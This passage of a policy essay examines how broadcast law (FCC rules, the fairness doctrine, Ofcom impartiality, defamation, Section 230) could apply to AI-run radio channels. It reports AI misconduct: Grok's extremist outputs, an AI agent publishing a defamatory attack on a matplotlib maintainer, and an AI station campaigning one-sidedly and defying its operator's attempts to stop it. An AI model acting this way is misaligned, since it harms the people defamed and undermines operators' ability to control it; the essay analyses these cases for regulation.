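Outside emergencies, enforcement depends mostly on audience complaints, and a listener who wants to complain first needs to know who runs the station. Listeners can find a broadcast station's licensee by looking up the call letters from its hourly announcement in FCC records. An internet station's name can be traced to its operator only if the operator has chosen to identify itself.

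A listener can complain to the station or the FCC, search the station's public inspection file for evidence, and file a petition to deny when the licence comes up for renewal. The petition must make specific allegations, supported by a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the facts. If it raises a substantial question that the FCC cannot resolve from the written filings, the FCC must hold a hearing.

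Viewers had no such right until a case about WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. About 45% of the people in its main service area were Black, but the station supported segregation and kept civil rights leaders off the air. In 1955 it interrupted a network interview with the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and blamed a technical fault. Everett Parker, a minister who led the United Church of Christ's campaign against the station, had volunteers secretly monitor a week of its programmes in March 1964. The church and two local Black leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, then asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence.

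The FCC replied that the complainants had no standing, meaning no legal right to take part. It granted standing only to people with an economic stake, such as rival broadcasters, or those who suffered electrical interference. It took the complaints seriously enough to renew the licence for just one year, but it held no hearing. In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), a federal appeals court overruled the FCC. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, wrote that the FCC could not represent listeners effectively without their help, and that responsible community groups could speak for them.

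The FCC held the hearing and renewed the licence again in 1968. It treated the challengers as if they carried the burden of proof and discounted most of their evidence. The following year the court itself cancelled the renewal because it found the record beyond repair. A non-profit group with Black and white directors took over the station in 1971 as a temporary operator, and the dispute over a permanent licence lasted until the end of the decade.

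The challengers won because they had made their own record of the broadcasts, which neither the station nor the FCC would have given them. Making such a record of an AI channel would be much easier, since a speech-recognition program can transcribe a stream around the clock for very little money. But an internet station has no licence renewal at which to present the evidence, and its listeners have no right to a hearing. Even with both, the challengers took five years to strip WLBT's owner of its licence, and an AI channel might change its model ten times in that period.

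### Whose knowledge counts when a model invents a crime

In 1990 two presenters at KROQ in Los Angeles had a fellow disc jockey ring their programme and confess to a murder. Detectives spent months looking for a victim who did not exist. After this and other hoaxes, the FCC adopted a rule specifically on broadcast hoaxes in 1992.

The rule covers false reports of crimes and catastrophes, but only if the licensee knew they were false and they directly caused substantial, foreseeable public harm. The harm must begin immediately and consist of actual damage to property or to the public's health or safety, or the diversion of police and other services from their duties. It counts as foreseeable only if the licensee could have expected it "with a significant degree of certainty". A disclaimer that clearly presents the programme as fiction creates a presumption that no harm was foreseeable.

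The KROQ presenters knew that the murder was invented. A company can know things only through people, so the law usually treats what employees know in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. If an AI presenter invents a murder, no employee knows that the story is false, and the company may not even know that its station mentioned one.

The FCC could try to treat the model's state as the licensee's knowledge. Andon, for example, had access to reasoning text that a model produced before it spoke. If that text described a plan to make up an explosion to entertain listeners, an investigator would have strong evidence that the model knew the report was false. Usually there would be no such plan, because models often produce false statements in the same way as true ones. Their reasoning text also does not always accurately describe how they reached an answer.

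Every operator knows that language models sometimes invent facts, but this general awareness does not satisfy the rule, which requires knowledge that "this information is false". To cover AI channels, a regulator would need to change the test to reasonable care and ask whether the operator had taken sensible steps to prevent invented emergencies and to catch them quickly.

The present rule works once someone has told the operator that a story is false. If a sheriff's office calls to say there was no explosion, and the channel repeats the story an hour later, the operator knew it was false. But the rule gives operators a reason to be hard to reach, unless the law separately requires a working contact. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the operator, because it does not label a news bulletin as fiction.

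### The German position on liability

In their joint position paper *KI und Medien* (2024), Germany's media authorities, Die Medienanstalten, state that providers are fully liable for automated and purely AI-generated material, just as they are for material that people have edited. The authorities reason that selecting, assembling and distributing AI-supported programmes is itself editorial work, so somebody can and must answer for it.

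The paper does not require a person to approve every item. A provider may check content before or after publication, but later checks must meet stricter requirements so that the content does not manipulate or harm people in the meantime. This resembles the choice the FCC offered in the Yale case, with an extra burden on providers that choose the cheaper method of checking afterwards. European Union law pursues a similar end by exempting AI-written text from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

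A position paper has no legal force, and checking content after publication is difficult when AI produces it. Ruth Meyer, who directs the Saarland media authority and coordinates the authorities' work on AI, has since written that AI output is hard to check because it is only partly reproducible (Meyer (2026), in *KI im Mediensektor*). An inspector who gives the same model the same instructions may get a harmless answer. Meyer concludes that some regulation should apply before publication, and the Saarland authority is working with a German AI research centre on ways to test whether models comply with media law. The authorities have also commissioned a legal opinion on AI search services, focusing on liability for false or unlawful content.

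### Defamation suits in the United States

American law on the same question is developing through defamation suits, so far mostly against model suppliers. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the publisher was at fault. Private individuals must show at least negligence, and public figures must show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

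The first of these suits to reach a judgment failed. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had recognised the answer as a fabrication (The Daily Upside, 2025). The judge also cited OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and found no evidence of negligence or of harm to Walters.

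Later claimants have done better. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck settled with Meta in August 2025. He also sued Google, whose Bard chatbot allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case against Google and described it as "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal (2026)). The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable.

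Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the strongest evidence of harm. Customers cancelled their contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). No such lawsuit existed. The company is seeking more than $100 million, and in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports. In Germany, a Munich court has already ruled against Google over an AI-generated statement. The winning side's lawyer, quoted on longform.social, interpreted the ruling to mean that providers cannot avoid responsibility on the grounds that AI produced the words.

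OpenAI's defence in the Walters case would help an AI channel less. In that case, one sceptical journalist read ChatGPT's answer, and the service had warned its users. A radio bulletin may reach thousands of listeners, and anyone who tunes in halfway through has seen no warning and accepted no terms of use.

Proving fault is harder, especially for public figures. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice test, the newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted a false advertisement it had published. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have that state of mind themselves. By the same reasoning, accurate information about a senator in a model's training data might not prove actual malice if nobody at the station knew about it. If nobody is responsible for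 individual items, there may be no one whose state of mind a public figure could use to meet the test.

Courts could hold an operator responsible for its own decisions about the model. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that they may consider whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying a model likely to produce false statements, or in failing to correct them after notice. Pennsylvania's supreme court considered a broadcaster's precautions in a similar way in a case from the early days of live radio. In 1935 the singer Al Jolson, appearing on an NBC programme produced by an advertising agency, departed from the script to call a Pennsylvania hotel "rotten". The hotel sued, and in 1939 the court ruled for NBC, which had checked the script and had no reason to expect the remark. An operator that puts a language model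 on air has good reason to expect some false statements, and it has no script to check beforehand.

### Section 230

An operator might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. That term covers anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing the information.

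Several lawyers think this rules out protection for AI output, because a chatbot composes new sentences and the company that runs it has therefore helped to create them. Krista Baughman, a First Amendment lawyer, argues this in a discussion of the Wolf River case (*Defamation by chatbot*), and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer agree (*Can AI Libel You?*). The best counterargument is that a model rearranges material from other people's websites, as a search engine does when it displays an extract. That might protect an accurate summary of a defamatory article, but the argument is much weaker when the model has invented the accusation. American courts have not settled the matter.

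Section 230 could apply differently to each company involved in an AI channel. A platform such as Twitch that merely hosts the stream has a good claim to protection, because the content comes from the operator. The operator could argue that the model supplier provided the words, and the supplier could argue that the operator did so through its instructions. Both might lose protection, since being partly responsible for the words is enough to lose it. A station that broadcasts only over the air can't use Section 230 at all, because the law covers computer services. An FM licensee therefore faces the full risk of a defamation suit over an AI presenter, while the operator of an identical internet stream can at least argue that Section 230 protects it.

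### Two explanations from xAI

The company responsible for Grok, the chatbot that answers users publicly on X, was easy to name. By the spring of 2025, xAI trained the model, ran the account and owned the platform.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

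Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and this time blamed an update to the code surrounding the model. It said the update had reactivated old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. The faulty code was active for 16 hours.

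Under broadcast rules, a licensee answers for both rogue employees and badly maintained equipment, so neither explanation would be an excuse. Both may well be true, but outsiders had to take most of what xAI said on trust because only xAI had the records of who changed what and when. Journalists could, however, read the instructions for Grok that xAI had published after May, including a new one not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The round-the-clock team did not prevent a 16-hour failure, while an unattended radio station has three hours to deal with a signal that is slightly too strong.

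### An attack with no known author

The opposite problem arose in February 2026, when nobody could find the operator. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from crabby-rathbun, an account run by an AI agent. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison (2026)). Shambaugh called the post defamatory.

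Shambaugh wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that activity records showed the agent had published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of uninterrupted work. The agent kept contributing to other projects afterwards, and he had to appeal publicly for its owner to come forward.

Somebody eventually answered for the agent anonymously, in an account Shambaugh published in a later post on The Shamblog. The operator described the agent as a social experiment, gave it replies of five to ten words and had usually told it to respond to comments without asking. The operator had not reviewed the attack before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack appeared. The agent had switched between models from several suppliers, so no supplier could see everything it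 was doing.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His uncertainty is a reason to make operators liable in every case. If liability depended on proof that a person had ordered the attack, an anonymous operator could escape it by saying that the agent had acted alone, and the victim could rarely prove otherwise.

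In the same week, the technology news site Ars Technica also published AI-generated falsehoods about Shambaugh. Its article on the story included quotations that the reporter's AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised by name. Shambaugh and the site's readers could hold Ars Technica to account because it had a known publisher, which the other publication did not.

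The agent also posted an argument against holding its operator responsible. It wrote that an employer can dismiss a bad subordinate, but an operator can do little except add a note to the instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked for that, and the account stopped posting.

### Duties for operators of AI channels

Shambaugh has called for rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable and let people trace who owns an agent. Station rules are a tested model for such duties, and an operator could meet most of them cheaply.

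| Duty | Station rule it adapts | What the operator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Named operator | Hourly station identification | Give its legal name and country on the channel's page, and announce its name once an hour |
| Working contact | Local or toll-free telephone number | Have a person answer urgent messages at any hour, with a separate line for emergency services |
| Retained logs | Two-year retention of station logs | Keep the output, the instructions, the model version, messages from outsiders and a record of every change |
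| Way to stop the channel | Three-minute and three-hour limits | Be able to cut the output within three minutes if it endangers people, and correct or remove other serious errors within three hours |

The contact has to be a person because an AI agent may treat a complaint as another message to answer or as an order to obey. Messages about the matplotlib post reached the agent long before they affected its operator.

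The logs would include the words broadcast, which American station logs do not. Britain already requires radio stations to keep recordings of their output for 42 days. Two years is reasonable for text because it takes up so little space. A presenter who talked without a break at 150 words a minute would produce about 216,000 words a day, and two years of that would fit into roughly one gigabyte. As with station logs, a complaint should extend the period until the parties resolve it. The record of changes matters as much as the words, because it would let an investigator check an explanation like xAI's.

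The stop control must work outside the agent, for example by cutting the stream at the server, because the Claude station's defiance showed that an operator should not depend on the agent's cooperation to end a broadcast. Under the FCC's rule for fully automated transmitters, the equipment shuts the station down if nobody corrects a fault in time. An AI channel could likewise go silent if its operator failed to confirm once a day that someone was still in charge. This would stop an abandoned channel, but not one run like the matplotlib agent, whose operator knew about the angry reaction and left it running.

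A legislature could connect these duties to liability. In a defamation suit, an operator that kept its logs, answered its contact line and stopped the channel promptly could use this as evidence of reasonable care. If the operator kept no logs, the court could presume it was at fault, so the person it harmed would not have to prove what happened inside a machine only the operator could examine.

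## Would a fairness doctrine work for AI channels?

An operator could keep full logs, answer every urgent call and still run a station that campaigns for one side all day. The United States had a rule against one-sided broadcasting, called the fairness doctrine, from 1949 to 1987, and Britain has a stricter one today. A legislature that disliked the Claude station's campaign might copy either rule, but it would first need to know what the rules achieved, what harm they did, and whether anyone could tell if an AI channel was complying.

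### What the doctrine required

The doctrine grew out of a dispute over station editorials. At the start of the 1940s the FCC objected to a Boston station, WAAB, that endorsed candidates and took sides in public controversies, and it told broadcasters not to editorialise. The FCC reversed this policy in its 1949 report, *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, which allowed stations to express opinions. But the report also required every licensee to spend a reasonable share of its time on controversial issues that mattered to its community, and to provide a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them.

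Licensees were free to choose the issues, the speakers and the type of programme, and the opposing side had no right to equal time. The FCC judged balance across a station's whole output, so a station could follow a one-sided documentary on Monday with an interview giving the other side the next week. From the early 1960s, however, a station that had aired one side had to give the other side free time if nobody would pay for it.

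In 1967 the FCC also codified two rules that gave particular people a right to reply. The personal attack rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Red Lion*, protected people whose character a station had attacked. Under the political editorial rule, a station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to notify the rival candidates and offer them a chance to respond.

The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the fairness doctrine. According to Hazlett and Sosa's *"Chilling" the Internet?* (1998), the agency would ask the station to answer a complaint, and could then rule that the station owed the other side airtime. If a station refused to cooperate, the FCC could revoke or refuse to renew its licence. It seldom did either, but WXUR in Media, Pennsylvania, a station under the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire, lost its licence in the early 1970s, partly for one-sided programming and partly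 for misleading the FCC about its plans.

The duty to cover controversial issues had even less effect. The FCC found a station in breach only once, in 1976. The station, WHAR in Clarksburg, West Virginia, had broadcast almost nothing about strip mining, a major local issue. Representative Patsy Mink had complained after it declined to play her recorded talk on the subject.

### The cigarette ruling

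The doctrine applied to cigarette advertisements as well as political talk. John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, asked the New York television station WCBS for time to answer its cigarette advertisements. The station replied that it had already covered the health risks in its news programmes. In 1967 the FCC sided with Banzhaf, reasoning that an advertisement presenting smoking as attractive took one side of a controversial public issue. Stations that ran such advertisements therefore had to give significant, though not equal, time to the case against smoking. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968.

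Stations then carried anti-smoking announcements, many of them free, until Congress took cigarette advertising off the air in January 1971. Cigarette consumption per American adult fell while the announcements ran and rose slightly after most of them disappeared along with the advertisements. Other things were changing too, including public knowledge of the health risks, but this is probably the best example of the doctrine giving audiences information that stations had a financial reason to leave out.

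The FCC called cigarettes a special case, but it had difficulty limiting the fairness doctrine to them. Environmental groups soon demanded time to answer advertisements for large cars, and Hazlett and Sosa list complaints about snowmobiles, trash compactors and Crest toothpaste. In 1974 the FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

### Complaints as a political weapon

Both major parties used the doctrine to pressure broadcasters they disliked. Hazlett and Sosa, drawing on a 1975 book by the former CBS News president Fred Friendly, describe a campaign that began under President Kennedy. In 1962 conservative radio programmes were attacking his planned nuclear test ban treaty. A committee that Democrats had set up and paid for demanded free reply time whenever a station broadcast such an attack.

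After the Senate approved the treaty, the Democratic National Committee used the same method in the 1964 election. It paid people to monitor right-wing radio and handed out a kit on how to demand airtime. The campaign sent 1,035 letters to stations and obtained 1,678 hours of free time. Bill Ruder, a former assistant secretary of commerce, later said the plan had been to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to go on. Many of the targets were small rural stations that carried the programmes for the fee, so even a modest legal bill could make a programme unprofitable.

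The committee also had a part in *Red Lion*. It had helped finance Fred Cook's book on Goldwater by ordering 50,000 copies in advance. Its monitors, not Cook, heard the attack on him, and it helped him file his complaints. The Supreme Court did not know any of this when it called the danger of self-censorship speculative.

President Nixon's staff adopted similar tactics. His aide Charles Colson telephoned the chairman or president of CBS about once a month, and White House staff threatened fairness complaints in talks with network executives. When CBS gave the Democrats time to respond to Nixon's speeches on Vietnam, the Republican National Committee demanded time to answer the Democrats. The FCC agreed, but an appeals court overturned its decision.

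A complaint-based duty on AI channels would be easier to abuse than the Fairness Doctrine was. To use the doctrine against hostile radio stations in the 1960s, the Democrats needed paid listeners and a kit explaining how to demand airtime. Today one campaigner with a speech-recognition program and a language model could monitor hundreds of stations and send each a well-argued complaint every day. A regulator would have to limit who could complain, or how often, and each limit would also keep out some genuine listeners.

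### How the doctrine ended

By the early 1980s the FCC had come to prefer competition to rules about content. In 1984 it opened an inquiry into whether the fairness doctrine was still constitutional, whether the public still needed it, and whether it discouraged speech. Its 1985 report concluded that the doctrine no longer served the public interest. But the FCC kept enforcing it, because Congress might have written it into law in 1959, which would have put it beyond the agency's power to repeal.

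An appeals court held in 1986 that Congress had not written the fairness doctrine into law. Congress then passed a bill to do so, but President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. In August the FCC abolished the doctrine in a case about WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York. A local peace group had complained that the station ran advertisements supporting a nuclear power plant without airing the case against it. The FCC had originally agreed with the group, but it now reversed itself and declared the doctrine both unconstitutional and bad policy.

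In *Syracuse Peace Council v. FCC* (1989), the appeals court upheld the repeal of the fairness doctrine on policy grounds, without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. The personal attack and political editorial rules survived until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to drop them because the agency had failed for years to justify them. The FCC deleted the last references to the doctrine from its rulebook in 2011. An American legislature that wanted a balance duty for AI channels would therefore have to write a new law and defend it in court.

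### Did the doctrine discourage controversy?

Hazlett and Sosa argue that the doctrine's two duties worked against each other. The duty to cover controversy was vague and easy to meet, while the duty to air contrasting views meant that any controversial programme could force a station to pay legal bills and give away airtime. A cautious station would therefore broadcast as little controversy as it could get away with.

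The 1985 report reached the same conclusion, mainly from what broadcasters said. The CBS presenter Dan Rather recalled that when he worked for a radio station owned by a Houston newspaper, the station's journalists worried about the FCC and the newspaper's did not. Broadcasters wanted the rule repealed, so their testimony deserves some suspicion. The report also included evidence of what stations did. When the drinks industry bought advertisements against a California ballot measure on recycling bottles, the measure's supporters wired 500 stations to demand free time from any that ran them. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements.

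Repeal made it possible to test the theory on the whole radio industry. For *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Hazlett and Sosa used an industry yearbook that lists each station's formats, the kinds of programme it broadcasts for more than 20 hours a week. They sorted the formats from 1975 to 1995 into music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religion, foreign-language and mixed.

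On AM radio, information formats rose from 4.3% of the total in 1975 to 27.6% in 1995. Almost all of the increase came after the repeal of the fairness doctrine in 1987, when the share was about 6.7%. On FM, the share rose only from 4.6% to 7.4% over the whole period. In 1981 the FCC had already dropped its guideline that AM stations should devote 8% of their time to non-entertainment programmes, but this had little effect on the share of information formats.

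The timing fits the theory, but other changes could explain much of the growth. FM sounds better than AM and had the larger audience by 1979, which left AM stations looking for something to replace music. Satellites made it cheap to distribute a national programme, and toll-free numbers made it cheap to call one. Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national in August 1988, a year after repeal, and its success gave other stations a model to copy. Music's move to FM cannot be the whole explanation, because AM formats had changed little by 1987. Limbaugh's effect is harder to separate from that of repeal, since a station under the doctrine might not have dared to carry his three-hour daily show. The doctrine also ended everywhere at once, so no stations remained under it for comparison.

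The figures also measure the amount of talk, not its variety. A station that swapped country music for Limbaugh counted as an increase in information. In 2007 the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, examined 257 news and talk stations belonging to the five largest commercial owners and found that 91% of their weekday political talk was conservative. The historian Paul Matzko, quoted in Econlib (2021), argues that this was because public radio had already attracted liberal listeners, leaving commercial stations with a mostly conservative market. The evidence suggests that the doctrine reduced the amount of political talk on the radio, but not that listeners heard more sides of an argument after it ended.

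### Britain's due impartiality rule

Britain kept its rule and enforces it. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires all broadcast news to be duly accurate and impartial. National radio and television services must also be duly impartial about political controversy and current public policy in their other programmes. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster doesn't have to give every view equal time or represent every argument.

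The period over which Ofcom judges balance depends on the importance of the subject. On ordinary controversies, a broadcaster can achieve balance over a series of linked programmes. On major ones, it must include a wide range of significant views in each programme, or in clearly linked programmes broadcast soon afterwards. Outside its news, local radio need only avoid giving undue prominence to particular views across its programmes as a whole.

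The code also separates the opinions of the broadcaster from those of its presenters. The company providing a service may not broadcast its own views on political controversies. Presenters outside the news may express theirs, provided that the audience also hears alternatives and that presenters do not use their regular appearances to promote a cause. An AI presenter does not fit this distinction neatly, because its opinions could be treated as the operator's, which the code bans, or as a presenter's, which the code permits with conditions. The classification could depend on whether the operator had asked for the opinion, but that would give operators who ignore their stations more freedom than those who write careful instructions.

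Two court cases involving GB News, a television and radio channel that employs politicians as presenters, show how hard the rules are to apply. On his programme, Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, read out the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump and, on another occasion, interviewed a correspondent about murders in Nottingham. Ofcom found breaches because its code bars politicians from reading the news in news programmes except in unusual circumstances. In February 2025 the High Court quashed both decisions. Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules* that the judge considered Rees-Mogg's show a current affairs programme, which could not also be a news programme. She also held that Ofcom could not infer partiality from the presenter's job alone and had to look at the full context.

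Ofcom then announced a plan to stop politicians from presenting news in any kind of programme. Broadcasters objected that nobody could define news. The owner of Talksport and Virgin Radio pointed out that a football score or a musician's death might count, according to *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters* (Tobitt, 2025). In October 2025 Ofcom left the rule unchanged and issued new guidance (Ofcom, 2025). The same problem would arise constantly on AI music stations like Andon FM's, where the presenter goes from playing a record to discussing a shooting and back within a minute.

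GB News lost the other case on 4 December 2026. In February 2024 it had broadcast an hour of a studio audience questioning the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. More than 500 people complained (Stanley, *A fine old mess*, 2026). Ofcom found that Sunak had enjoyed a "mostly uncontested platform" and fined the channel £100,000. GB News said it had planned a similar programme with the Labour Party, which put the idea on hold when Ofcom began to investigate. The judge replied that the channel should have made other arrangements, saying "There was no plan B" (RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). She dismissed the challenge to the breach decision and refused permission to challenge the fine (Crane, *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*, 2026). GB News is considering an appeal.

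The judgment came almost 34 months after the programme. After that long, an AI channel would probably no longer be running the software under investigation.

Critics argue that Ofcom is too lenient even so. Barnett (2026, *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*) describes two former Ofcom executives' analysis of a week of GB News evening programmes. Of the 42 subjects covered, 39 were news events of the day, which makes the line between news and current affairs look artificial. Barnett thinks Ofcom invented the distinction, although the High Court relied on it in 2025. Ministers told Mortimer (2026, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*) that they were exploring what to do about MPs who work as presenters, but they have not yet changed the law.

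### Applying the doctrine to the Claude station

Suppose the Claude station on Andon FM had held an American radio licence in January 2026, and the fairness doctrine had still been in force. A listener who objected to its coverage of Renee Good's death would first have to name a controversial issue of public importance. People disagreed about several things connected with the shooting, such as whether the agent had acted lawfully, whether immigration agents should have been in Minneapolis in such numbers, and whether the government's immigration policy was right.

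The contrasting view depends on which issue is chosen. If the issue was the shooting, the contrasting view was the administration's claim that the agent had fired in self-defence. If the issue was immigration policy, it was the case for strict enforcement, which someone could make while condemning the shooting.

The FCC usually had to accept a licensee's reasonable definition of the issue. In 1972 NBC broadcast a documentary about workers who had lost their pensions, and the FCC found it one-sided about private pensions in general. NBC said the programme was only about the failures of some pension plans, and a panel of appeals judges sided with NBC. The judges were protecting a decision that journalists had made. No journalist made such a decision at the Claude station, and Andon itself thought the choice of story was probably arbitrary. If the FCC deferred to Andon, it would be accepting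 a definition written after the complaint arrived.

The station would easily meet the duty to cover controversial issues, since it discussed almost nothing else. The FCC might ask whether an issue mattered to the station's community, but an internet station has no particular community. The FCC admitted in 1979 that it had never defined "community" for fairness purposes, even for ordinary stations.

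The station would probably fail the duty to air contrasting views. It condemned the White House and played protest songs, and mentioning the administration's account only to attack it would not have been enough. The FCC also expected stations to let people who really held an opposing view speak for it. An AI presenter could write a fluent defence of the agent, perhaps a better one than a nervous guest would manage, but nobody would be speaking from conviction. The station could have complied more safely by playing an official's statement or taking a call from a supporter of the policy, as its software allowed.

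If a segment had also accused a named official of lying, the personal attack rule might have applied. The station would then have had to notify the official and offer time to reply. An agent with email access could do this automatically, but only if it recognised its own words as an attack.

The FCC would have judged balance over a reasonable period, not within one programme, but it never set a fixed number of days. The campaign lasted for weeks, long enough for the other side to have appeared, so the station could not plausibly have claimed that balance was still to come. For AI channels, a legislature would do better to fix the period, perhaps at a month. A month would give a station time to correct itself, and the same model would usually be running the station throughout.

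A regulator would probably have found a breach and ordered Andon to air the opposing case. Andon could have tried to comply by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, but this agent might well not have followed it.

British rules would lead to the same result more directly. On a national station, the shooting would count as a major matter, so the other side would have to appear in the same programme or one soon after it. A local station would very likely have broken the rule against giving undue prominence to one set of views.

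The doctrine produces a stranger result for the GPT station, which mentioned real political entities about once a day. The station harmed nobody, but it would have been in much the same position as WHAR, the station that ignored strip mining. To comply, its operator would have had to make a music presenter discuss political controversies.

### Measuring balance in AI output

In Britain, people still measure balance mostly by watching programmes. For *GB News seems to have become Reform TV* (2026), Rusbridger recruited 20 experienced journalists to rate 15 hours of the channel's peak-time output. Four AI stations broadcast more than six times that much in a day, so anyone checking them would need software. AI companies have already built some of the necessary tools to test their own chatbots.

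OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: expressing a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. They stayed close to neutral on mild questions and did worst on emotionally charged ones, particularly liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

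That last figure would mean little for a broadcaster. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, which makes the percentage small. A single station that campaigned all day would also barely change an average over millions of conversations, even though its listeners would hear only campaigning.

The test Anthropic published in November 2025 uses pairs of requests. One request might be for an argument that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other for an argument that the Republican approach is better. A grading model compares the two answers for depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. It judged 94% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's pairs even-handed and 95% of Claude Opus 4.1's, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

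The same test recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments, and these figures were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5. A model can therefore treat both parties equally by writing an equally one-sided essay for each. This is acceptable in a chatbot, because the user asked for the essay. A radio station using such essays would be balanced only if it broadcast both.

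Anthropic released the questions and grading instructions for others to use, and has repeated the test on later models. In its comparison of graders, GPT-5 agreed with Anthropic's grading model on 92% of the pairs, while human raters agreed with one another on only about 85%. If people disagree that often, a regulator could not fairly punish a station for scoring a few points below its rivals.

Public opinion may also differ from the companies' scores. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents thought nearly all the leading models leaned left, although the perceived slant shrank when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

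None of these tests would have predicted the Claude station's campaign, because they measure how a model answers questions someone else chose. On Andon FM, the agent chose the subject, returned to it for weeks and picked the songs. A model could answer every paired question fairly and still devote all its station's news to one party's scandals. Anthropic's published comparison also did not include Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model that ran the station.

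A test for channels would have to start from the transcript. Software could mark each passage about a public controversy, record which positions it supported, and add up the time given to each position over a month. To check the choice of subjects, a regulator could compare the station's stories with those on a range of other outlets. It could also run a copy of the station offline and feed it matching news reports with the parties swapped. If the copy campaigned about one report and ignored its match, that would be good evidence of a slant, but the regulator would need many runs to be confident, because two copies of one agent can develop very differently. People should still review a sample, because the grading model may share the slant of the model it is grading.

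Ofcom has begun to explore this kind of analysis. RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news* (2026) describes a pilot in Ofcom's 2026/27 plan that will use language models to analyse news content at scale. Ofcom has not announced that it will use them to judge impartiality, and a language model's label of "one-sided" would be a weak basis for a fine. Such labels would be more useful for finding the few hours in a month of output that a person should review.

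### Government pressure on models' viewpoints

A government that can measure neutrality may also want to define it. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model fails these conditions, the supplier may have to pay for removing it. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

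The order covers only what the government buys, and a customer has more freedom than a regulator to specify what it wants. But suppliers often sell much the same model to everyone, so a change they make to win federal contracts could also reach radio stations. The order's one example of bias is a set of ideas that the president's opponents tend to support, which makes its definition of neutrality a political position.

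The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a broader approach on 1 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the draft policy statement treats quietly steering a model's output towards aims that users would not reasonably expect as deception, even if the company is trying to comply with a state law. The FTC reasons that people expect the most accurate and faithful response to their request.

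The reasoning does not transfer easily to an AI station, because its listeners make no request, but part of the idea might. An operator would mislead its audience if it advertised an impartial news service while secretly telling its presenter to favour one party, but not if it openly described the station as partisan. The proposal would not cover the Claude station, because nobody had steered it.

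### The case for a balance duty, and the objections

The best argument for a balance duty on AI channels is that it would often restrict nobody's opinion. When the FCC made a preacher's station carry a reply, it interfered with something the owner wanted to say. Nobody at Andon wanted to campaign about Minneapolis, so requiring the station to air the administration's case would not have interfered with the company's own message, and listeners would have learned more.

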